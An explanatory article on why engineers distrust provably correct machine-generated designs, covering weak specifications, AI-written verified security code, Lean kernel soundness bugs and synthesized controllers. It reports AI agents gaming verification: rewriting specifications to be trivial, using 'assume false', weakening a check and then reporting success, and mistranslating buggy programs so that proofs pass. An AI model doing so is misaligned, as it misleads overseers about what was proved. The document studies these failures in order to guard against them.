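# Why practitioners reject provably correct machine-generated designs

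## What is a provably correct design, and what does it mean to refuse one?

A provably correct design is a program, controller, circuit or piece of mathematics that comes with a computer-checkable proof that it meets a precise statement of what it must do. For decades people had to write such proofs by hand, and few did. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that proving a program correct takes far more human work than writing it. Machines can now write the design and the proof together, but the people who would use these designs still sometimes reject them, or accept them only if they meet further conditions.

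Refusing a provably correct design seems odd at first, because a proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Whether the refusal is unreasonable depends on exactly what the proof guarantees and what people are refusing.

### Specification, proof and checker

A specification is a precise statement of what a design must do. The implementation is the design itself, such as the code that will run. A proof shows that the implementation meets the specification, and a program called a checker accepts or rejects the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write verified programs, requires a system to supply the implementation, specification and proof together. Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish the documentation, which describes in ordinary language what the program is for. The checker does not use the documentation. It compares the code only with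 the formal specification, so it cannot detect when the specification misstates what its author wanted.

Dafny and Verus, two systems for verified programming, split a program's correctness into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must be proved before the program counts as meeting its specification. An automatic solver proves most of them, with hints from the programmer. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof step by step, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Either way, the guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. That includes the specification, the checker, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, and the hardware.

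An engineer can verify a design after making it. Eclipse's *Engineering approaches for supervisory controller development*, a guide from an open-source software project, describes this process for a supervisory controller, the software that coordinates the parts of a machine (for example, so that pushing the emergency button stops all the motors). The engineer models the controller, and a model checker goes through every situation the controller could meet. This either guarantees that the model meets its requirements or produces a counterexample. If there is a counterexample, the engineer changes the model and tries again.

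The alternative is synthesis, the automatic construction of a design from a specification or from examples. For a controller, the engineer writes down the requirements and a simple model of the machine, and an algorithm constructs the design. The controller is correct by construction, meaning that the method guarantees it meets its specification, so it doesn't need to be checked against that specification afterwards. The engineer works instead on the requirements and on what Eclipse calls validation, which asks whether they were the right requirements.

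Let S(x, y) mean that output y is acceptable for input x. Verifying a given design f means proving that S(x, f(x)) holds for every x. Synthesis starts from S alone and finds an f for which this is true. Often many designs qualify, and the algorithm picks one. A specification is underspecified when it leaves choices open, so that designs nobody wanted also satisfy it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, call a specification complete if everything that satisfies it is also what the user intended. They add that nobody can define completeness formally, because it depends on what the user had in mind. Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, likewise write that synthesis, including their own method, does away with verification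 and debugging, assuming the specification expresses the designer's wishes correctly and completely.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

*Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a programming language whose compiler contains a language model, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. Suppose a customer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that for every input list, the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification.

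The proof takes one line. A list is out of order only if some item is larger than the item after it, and an empty list has no items, so it is in order. Any sound checker will rightly accept this proof, so the program is provably correct even though it is useless.

A second requirement, that the output contain the same items as the input, rules this program out. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns a list that lacks all three items, so it violates the specification and cannot be proved correct. The customer needs a real sorting method, such as insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place in a list that is already in order. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) divides its Rocq treatment into the two proofs now needed, one that the output is a permutation of the input and one that it is sorted. For insertion sort, both proofs go step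 by step. The list starts out empty, which counts as sorted. Putting an item in its right place keeps the list in order and adds that item without losing any other. So after every step the list is sorted and contains exactly the items taken so far, which after the last step are all the items in the input.

ThePhrase "the same items" also needs a precise definition. If it means only that every number in one list also occurs in the other, [1, 2] passes as the sorted form of [2, 1, 2]. The output must be a permutation of the input, so each number has to occur equally often in both lists.

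Bursuc and colleagues report a real case in which a language model returned the empty list. The specification, which their collection took from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER, was for a function that should sort a list and remove duplicates. It required that the result be in order and that it contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the result. Lean accepted the model's proof. No number occurs in an empty result, so both sides of that "exactly when" are false for every number and the condition holds. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also pass. The researchers inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from other languages.

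With the permutation requirement in place, each list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output. In *Djinnlang*, the language model has to prove that "less than or equal to" ranks any two items, because otherwise there could be several right answers. The specification constrains nothing else about the program, so a fast program, a slow one, and one that no person can follow all satisfy it equally well.

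### What the machines produce

A synthesized controller runs a system that operates indefinitely. At each step it reads inputs from sensors and sets outputs for actuators, and it must meet its specification however its environment behaves. A standard small example is an arbiter, which decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold and what must eventually happen. Bloem and colleagues describe the construction as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the specification is met. The controller is a strategy that wins against every possible environment. In the worst case, the time needed to find one grows exponentially with the size of the specification if it only rules out bad events, and doubly exponentially for the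 full standard logic.

Synthesized programs take an input, return an output and stop, as a sorting routine does. The synthesizer may write all of the program or only part of it. In program sketching, which Bloem and colleagues mention as an application, the programmer writes the easy parts and leaves holes, which the compiler fills so that the whole program satisfies a specification. Automatic repair tools similarly locate code that is probably faulty and construct a replacement. Other synthesizers start from a handful of example inputs and outputs. The guarantee then covers only those examples, and underspecification is normal.

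When a machine finds a proof, the proof is the product and the theorem statement serves as the specification. Bursuc and colleagues took mathematics as the model for what could happen to code. In 2025 the system Seed-Prover, together with a geometry engine, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI then moved on to research mathematics. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on a browser tool for trying out proof assistants, OpenAI has released a large collection of AI-generated manuscripts, many with Lean versions, and researchers have found AI-generated mathematics in which the argument in words does not match its formal counterpart.

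Bursuc and colleagues call AI-written code with proofs vericoding. A language model receives a formal specification with gaps for the code and the proof, and fills them in. If the checker rejects the result, the model gets the error messages and tries again. On most tasks it had five attempts. In Dafny, 82 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the 2025 models they tried, compared with 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Older synthesis algorithms come with a mathematical argument that their outputs are correct. Nobody has such an argument for a language model, so all the assurance comes from the checker.

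### Grounds for refusal

Imagine an engineer who receives a sorting routine along with its proof and sends it back. She could have any of five reasons.

She may doubt the specification, and *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives her some reason to. The researchers reran an existing method for generating verified programs, using the model Claude Opus 4.7, and the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the results on a standard set of small programming tasks. About 95 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what the output must be. For those programs, the verifier had established only properties such as termination. The method's sample prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its example, but a reader who saw only "99.1 percent verified" would be misled about what had been proved.

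A practitioner may doubt the checker or another part of the trusted base, such as the compiler, which could have a bug. She may also suspect that the machine that wrote the proof found a way around the check. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen their results for commands such as "assume false", from which anything follows, and for specifications that a model had rewritten so that they were trivial to meet.

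She may accept that the proof is flawless but object that the design is opaque, meaning that a competent person cannot work out how or why it does what it does. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe the output of synthesis tools as mostly unreadable, and an engineer who expects to repair or extend the routine in a few years has a practical reason to read it.

A readable routine can still lack design intent, meaning the reasons behind the choices in a design, including the alternatives the designer rejected. Insertion sort is a few lines long and most programmers can follow it, but the code doesn't show whether the designer chose it because the lists would always be short. If that was the reason, a later engineer with long lists should replace it. If a machine picked it from many correct candidates, there may be no such reason to recover.

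Or she may ask who is responsible for the routine if it fails. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 29.3 percent gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6 percent for a human-authored one. A stronger specification or a second checker would not address this concern.

### Refusal, conditions and plain non-use

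There are many ways to accept a design with conditions. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, does not strictly ban AI. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires contributors to disclose which tools they used and how, vouch for all the code, and understand it. A contribution must pass automated checks, and then a human maintainer must approve it. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library, "merely true", that would accept AI-generated proofs without human review once they passed the checks; thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* quotes the proposal in full. Mathlib's maintainers could therefore refuse a proof that "merely true" would accept, even if nobody disputed its correctness.

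Where a failure could kill people, a regulator may ask for tool qualification or a safety case as a condition of accepting a design, which is different from rejecting it. Tool qualification formally shows that engineers can rely on a tool, so that its output needs less checking. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Often a company doesn't use provably correct designs, but nobody there has refused one. If it never trained anyone to read a specification, for example, it has not evaluated a synthesized controller and rejected it. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), which took place at the engineering company Bosch, a verification expert named scalability, time cost and the required technical knowledge as the barriers to formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques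 that includes all these proofs. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to bringing these techniques into industry, reports that most tools are research prototypes without professional maintenance, that the good ones are often very expensive, and that deadlines leave no time to adapt them. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) lists an earlier study based on interviews with 31 practitioners in US aerospace, in which the top barriers were education, tools and the work environment.

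An objection to opacity is sometimes hard to tell from a lack of training. One safety and security expert in the Bosch study predicted that few people would accept formal methods because too many cannot understand the notation. The notation itself may be too opaque, or these people may only need a training course.

### What would count as evidence

Clear evidence of rejection would show people who had the design and its proof, could have used the design without much expense or difficulty, and turned it down, preferably giving a reason.

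Experiments provide the closest evidence. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to pick the better patch in each of several pairs of patches for security flaws. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch in each pair and a language model the other, and let them choose again. In fact, language models had written all of them. Each participant's group determined whether the patch they had chosen was labelled as human or AI. There were signs that participants dropped their choice more often when it was labelled as AI, and the label is the likely cause of any such difference. Some participants admitted to the bias, although most didn't mention the label when explaining their choices. The patches had passed tests, but nobody had proved them correct,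 so the result is evidence about distrust of machine authorship and only indirect evidence about distrust of proofs.

Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. Of the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9 percent rated their initial trust in AI-authored changes lower than in human ones, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. Both findings can be true, since a full change to a project raises questions of context and upkeep that a single revision does not. However, the survey percentages do not measure how many designs practitioners rejected.

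Adoption records, where they exist, are strong evidence of which designs went into service, but a design can be missing from them for many reasons, including cost. Refused contributions are more informative because the reviewer usually gives a reason. The Lean community wrote that, as of March 2026, AI-written code failed "by a large margin" to meet mathlib's standards for generality, fit with the rest of the library, and maintainability. This is a general judgment by reviewers, and a count of contributions that passed every automated check but still failed review would be stronger evidence.

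A researcher's remark that engineers are reluctant is much weaker evidence than any of these. Kress-Gazit and Torfah write that developers hesitate to use automatic synthesis and rely on code they wrote and maintain themselves, and that a common argument against synthesis is the complexity of its output. They offer no survey, experiment or count. Both know the field firsthand and may well be right. But they also write that synthesis tools have barely been used outside the scientific community, and developers who have never tried a tool can tell us little about why its users would reject what it produces.

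## Can a design be proved correct and still be wrong?

A design can be proved correct and still be wrong, because a proof shows only that the design meets its specification, and only if every part of the trusted base works. An engineer who doubts a proved design may therefore have a real concern. How justified her doubt is depends on where faults have turned up in practice and whether some other check would have found them.

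### Security software that passed every proof

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), of the German security company secunet, describes what happened when AI coding agents wrote a collection of security software and proved properties of it as they went. The software includes encryption routines, some of them meant to withstand quantum computers, and implementations of the protocols behind secure web connections, private networks and remote logins.

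The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that tools can analyze mathematically. A tool called GNATprove read the annotated code and generated 49,280 proof obligations. Automatic solvers proved nearly all of them, and the agents wrote proofs in Isabelle for the few they could not handle. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code, annotations or proof steps. The exception is a hash map, a data structure for looking things up, which accounts for 5,039 of the obligations and whose code and specification a person wrote.

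GNATprove can establish three increasingly strong guarantees. The weakest is that the program never uses a variable before giving it a value. The second, absence of run-time errors, adds that no calculation overflows and no instruction reads outside an array. The strongest, functional correctness, means that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies. Most of the collection reached only the middle level.

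| Module | What the proof covers | What else checked it |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption | Functional correctness | Official test vectors |
| X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Official test vectors, timing tests |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS (post-quantum schemes) | No run-time errors | Official test vectors |
| LMS/HSS signatures (post-quantum) | No run-time errors; a new key's first signature verifies | Official test vectors, reference programs |
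| IKEv2 (private networks) | No run-time errors | Connection to strongSwan |
| TLS 1.3 and a chat client | No run-time errors | Test vectors, connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
| Certificate authority | No run-time errors; functional correctness of the parsing | Unit tests, use over TLS |
| SSH (remote login) | No run-time errors | Connection to OpenSSH |
| Hash map (human-written) | Functional correctness | Unit tests |

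FrodoKEM, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, comes in several sizes called parameter sets. One step packs the bits of a message into a grid of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest parameter set and wrong for the larger ones. Packing too few bits causes no overflow, so every proof obligation held. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results, also passed for the smallest set, so only the tests for the larger sets exposed the defect.

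In SSH, the two computers derive their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The standard prescribes

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a letter that identifies the key, and ‖ means that one item follows another. The agent swapped H and X. Every obligation held, and the opening handshake seemed to work, because it depends only on H. Then the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, and the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense. Two copies of the agent's own program would have derived the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly, so testing the program against itself would not have helped.

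Philipp classifies the FrodoKEM defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but according to his own table, the proofs for both FrodoKEM and SSH covered only run-time errors. Nobody had formally specified how many bits to pack or in which order to hash. The two defects are therefore little evidence of how often code proved functionally correct is still wrong. Even a proof of functional correctness could have missed such defects, because the agent wrote both the specifications and the code and could have repeated the same misreading of the standard in both.

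The agent sometimes weakened a check and then reported success.

A proof about what a program computes doesn't cover some properties, such as how long the program takes to run. If a decryption routine takes slightly longer with some keys than with others, an attacker who measures the time can learn something about the key, even though every output is right. Philipp ran several of the encryption routines through two timing tools, and the agent had to keep working on the code until it passed. The tools would still miss any leak that their tests don't trigger.

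Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less human time than verifying similar software by hand, based on a single comparison that he calls illustrative only. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including review and the time spent building the agent's instruction file lowers the factor to about 20. Both figures are for proving the absence of run-time errors, which is a weaker guarantee than functional correctness, so they don't show how much work proving functional correctness would take.

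### When the proof is about a different program

Philipp's agents wrote in a language that a prover can read. Most software is written in languages such as Python, so someone must first translate the program into the prover's language, and the proof then applies to the translation, not the original program.

In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) measured how much can go wrong at this step by pairing each of 103 small Python programs with a buggy version. An unrestricted AI agent using the Dafny verifier produced proofs for 98 percent of the correct programs and 98 percent of the buggy ones, so someone who received such a proof would have learned nothing about whether the program worked.

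One of Lahiri's examples shows how this can happen even when the verifier works correctly. A function should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. The buggy version adds 1 only once, to the total, so for the list [0, 0] it returns ½ instead of 1. No sound verifier will accept a proof that this version is correct for all lists. But an agent could get a proof by translating the program as if it added 1 to every number, or by assuming that the list has only one item, in which case the bug makes no difference.

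Lahiri's remedy is to split the work into stages, so that the agent translating the program does not know what the proof has to show. Using Dafny, the staged method reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92 percent of those verdicts were right. Most of the remaining mistakes came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program has to handle. This is a large improvement, but people usually expect a proof to be far more reliable than that.

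### Compilers and operating systems

Even a perfect proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Philipp's guarantees hold for the SPARK source, but an unverified compiler produced the code that ran. His programs also get random numbers and network connections from code outside SPARK. GNATprove checks that the programs use this outside code according to its stated contract, but not that the outside code satisfies the contract.

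The best evidence on these layers comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), in which Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

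The developers of CompCert, one of the compilers tested, had proved most of it correct in the proof assistant Coq. The testers found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, in the part that read the source program, which the proof did not cover at the time. They also found that CompCert's formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that the processor cannot represent. They found no wrong-code bugs in the verified core after about six years of processor time.

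Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were at the border between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about the operating system or the network. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified distributed systems.

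In both studies, the proved parts were reliable, and the faults lay outside what the proofs covered. The defects Philipp reported fit the same pattern, although AI agents wrote his code and experts wrote the earlier systems. Engineers are therefore right to ask exactly which part of a product a proof covers.

### The Lean kernel in the summer of 2026

All of this assumes that the proof checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept such proofs.

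The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Nobody had found an exception. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, made with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

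The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean users define a type of object by listing the ways to build one, and such a definition can refer to itself inside another type. For example, a tree may consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes a definition like this by generating a simpler auxiliary one. In doing so, it dropped unused parameters without checking them, so they could contain a malformed expression. Ordinary Lean code first goes through a front end that would have caught the problem, so exploiting the bug required a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls it a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

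Many users rely on independent checkers to guard against such mistakes. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. A week-old version of it also accepted the disproof. That version checked the spot that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had just fixed, and the false proof took a form that got past both checkers. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its author had copied the design of that part.

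Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's design makes such trouble more likely. In Isabelle, which Paulson originally developed, programmers derive data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. This work is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel is larger because it has rules for data types and recursive functions built in. Paulson grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

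More evidence on this last point emerged within weeks, and it was mixed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system to search for further mistakes in the official kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught all those found by the start of August. Later that month, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed more repairs. One false proof had passed both the official kernel and nanoda, while nanoda had caught two others. A memory-handling fault could have led the official kernel to accept a proof of False, but it did not affect nanoda, which doesn't use the same supporting software. A second checker is therefore worth having, though two checkers can share a mistake. The bug hunters were deliberately searching for these faults, so it remains unclear how often a second checker would catch an error in routine use.

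A bug outside the kernel can mislead people too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows Lean's interface marking a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem as checked. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting up text, and the developers have since fixed it.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few soundness bugs in the years before AI models became good at looking for them. Some users feared that an AI agent, asked for a hard proof, would exploit a kernel bug because that was easier, but he has not yet seen an agent do this without being told to. A mathematician who checks her own proof has little reason to fear these bugs, since triggering one takes an odd construction that she is unlikely to write by accident. There is more reason to run extra checks on millions of lines from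 a system that has been searching for anything the kernel will accept.

Those checks have improved. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by mid-October Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a proof that one of these kernels, con-leche, is consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The proof does not cover the compiler and software that run con-leche. To guard against faults there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

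### What "checked in Lean" has to mean

A sound kernel shows only that the code proves the statement written in the code. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI. His main example was the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI had released the month before, about 45 percent of them with Lean code.

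He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the statement in ordinary mathematical language. His example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

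An expert will spot that mistake in seconds, but other statements are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it. To understand just the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list incomplete and the statement false. But a proof would not reveal a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove, as in the sorting specification that an empty list satisfied.

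Buzzard counts about 38 OpenAI theorems, out of the 290 that came with Lean code, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it had.

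The second question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He made no claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the other two questions in full. The third is whether the code proves the theorem as stated, and the fourth is whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Code can fail the third test by adding an axiom that makes the theorem easy, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to use only Lean's standard axioms and to make sure that Lean actually compiles the file containing the main theorem. A tool called Comparator automates part of this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies one file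 with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. To check whether the code exploits a kernel bug, the user can run the additional kernels.

Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's proofs would fail any of these tests, but he complained that nobody had yet run them systematically. The mathematician Terence Tao had made a similar point in August in *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), writing that people who are not Lean experts find it hard to check whether a collection of Lean files proves what its authors claim. He also announced a public registry to help with this checking.

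In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Hales (2026) discusses Lean's reliability. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and the formal proof later took about 20 work-years. He values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. He offers some reassurance about Lean's underlying logic. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic that Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply a contradiction in the extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect to find one there.

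Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, describes a "summer of soundness bugs" in Lean and a deeper worry that Hales and Tao share. If AI produces and checks proofs in bulk, people may stop understanding why the proofs hold, and may no longer be able to judge whether to trust the whole chain of checks. This could happen quickly. By Hales's figures, the Kepler proof had about 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's system wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat in 11 days.

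### Doubts that more checking can settle

More checking works well for someone who doubts the kernel. It doesn't quite end the regress that Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton raised, in which every verifier needs another verifier, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs in different languages, and each new program makes that less likely. The main obstacle is size. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

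More checking cannot show whether the specification is the right one. A faithful translation of mathematical prose into Lean requires resolving the prose's ambiguities, and in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that this is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. Neither finding makes the theorem doubtful. If the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof establishes it even if the written argument is flawed. The first result is about all possible texts and doesn't prevent a careful person from comparing one formal statement with one sentence, which someone still has to do.

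There are ways to make mistakes in a specification easier to catch. Philipp would like standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their ordinary documents. With a formal version of the SSH standard, the swapped fields would have caused a proof obligation to fail. The formal specification could still contain a mistake, but many implementers would read it and could notice. Philipp also suggests having several agents work from the same standard independently, so that a misreading by one shows up as a disagreement, although agents built on the same model may well misread it in the same way. Lahiri points out that users can judge concrete examples even if they can't read formal notation. A developer who has never seen Dafny can still tell that the list [0, 0] should give 1.

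These simpler checks found both of Philipp's defects. Good evidence therefore supports an engineer who wants to see the specification and some independent tests before she relies on a proved design. The summer's kernel bugs alone would be a much weaker reason to refuse it, since she can check the proof with several other kernels.

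## Why are synthesized controllers hard for engineers to accept?

An engineer who doubts an AI-written program can read it as well as test it. Reading helps much less with many synthesized controllers, which may come as a long list of numbered states or a circuit of several thousand gates. These controllers may also do things nobody asked for. Both problems have to do with how an algorithm turns a specification into a controller.

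### From a game to a controller

Researchers call this kind of construction reactive synthesis because the controller must keep reacting to its environment for as long as it runs. The algorithm must find a winning strategy in the game described earlier between the system and its environment.

For a specification that only rules out bad events, the standard method works backwards from those events. It starts with all the positions the game could reach and deletes those in which a bad event has happened. Then it deletes every position where some input from the environment leads to a deleted position whatever the system does, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to delete. If the starting position has been deleted, no controller can meet the specification, and researchers call it unrealizable. Otherwise, the system can win by always picking an output that leads to a remaining position,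 and a controller that follows this strategy is correct by construction. Requirements that something must eventually happen take further rounds of computation to ensure that the controller makes progress as well as avoiding bad events.

Often several outputs lead to surviving positions. All of them are correct, so the algorithm picks one by its own rule, and the engineer can't control the choice unless she wrote a requirement that determines it.

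### An arbiter with three requirements

Kress-Gazit and Torfah show what this can lead to with an arbiter for two processes that share a resource. The input r₁ is true whenever the first process requests the resource, and the output g₁ is true whenever the arbiter grants it. The signals r₂ and g₂ do the same for the second process. The specification has three formulas:

□(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂)

□(r₁ → ◇g₁)

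□(r₂ → ◇g₂)

The square □ means "at every step" and the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later step". The symbols ¬, ∨ and → mean "not", "or" and "if … then". The first formula requires mutual exclusion. At every step at least one of the two grants is off, so the processes never have the resource at the same time. The second and third formulas require that every request from either process is eventually granted.

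Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe two controllers that satisfy all three formulas. One responds to requests, and when both processes ask at once it serves the first process before the second. The other grants the resource to each process in turn, forever, without looking at the requests at all. Here is how the two could behave over six steps, if the responsive controller answers at the step after a request:

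| Step | Who asks | Responsive controller grants | Alternating controller grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Nobody | First process |
| 2 | Both | Nobody | Second process |
| 3 | Nobody | First process | First process |
| 4 | Nobody | Second process | Second process |
| 5 | Second process | Nobody | First process |
| 6 | Nobody | Second process | Second process |

Each controller grants every request and never gives the resource to both processes at once. (The alternating controller happens to serve the second process at step 2, the same step as its request, and this counts because ◇ includes the present step.) Most people would still call the alternating controller wrong. Anyone who knows what requests and grants are for will assume that a process gets the resource because it requested it, but the specification doesn't include that requirement.

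The responsive controller is probably what the user wanted, but it grants nothing at the start and favours the first process when both make requests, and the user chose neither behaviour. Engineers can find such decisions by changing one output in one state and checking whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification did not require that output. Researchers can also compute a skeleton, a version of the controller that marks each output as true, false or open. The skeleton of the responsive controller marks the initial outputs and the priority rule as open, so an engineer could quickly see what she had left to the algorithm.

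The simple check works less well on the alternating controller. Only one state grants g₁, and if that grant is turned off, the first process never gets the resource and the second formula fails. The check would therefore classify the grant as required by the specification, even though taking turns was a free choice. Kress-Gazit and Torfah mention more elaborate checks that change several outputs together.

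The obvious remedy is to add the missing requirement, but this is harder than it looks. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the arrow in the second and third formulas with "if and only if", giving □(r₁ ↔ ◇g₁) and the same for the second process. Taken literally, no controller can satisfy that. Suppose the first process does not ask at step 2 but does ask at step 3. Because it didn't ask at step 2, the formula forbids any grant from step 2 onwards, and because it asked at step 3, the formula requires one. A year later Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, used a longer formula that does work:

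(r₁ R ¬g₁) ∧ □(g₁ → (r₁ ∨ ○(r₁ R ¬g₁)))

Here ∧ means "and", ○ means "at the next step", and r₁ R ¬g₁ means that there is no grant up to and including the step of the next request. So the first process receives no grant before its first request. After a grant, it receives no more until it makes another request, unless it was still requesting when the grant was given.

A synthesis tool would have caught the faulty "if and only if" version, because tools report when a specification is unrealizable and can often supply inputs that defeat every controller. But they give no warning when a specification is too weak, so the engineer receives a controller that may be the alternating one.

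### Winning by breaking the assumptions

Few controllers work in every environment. Kress-Gazit and Torfah also consider an arbiter that may grant access only while an outside signal is on. If the signal never comes on, the arbiter cannot answer any request, so the specification is unrealizable until the engineer adds the assumption that the signal keeps coming on. The specification then has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold".

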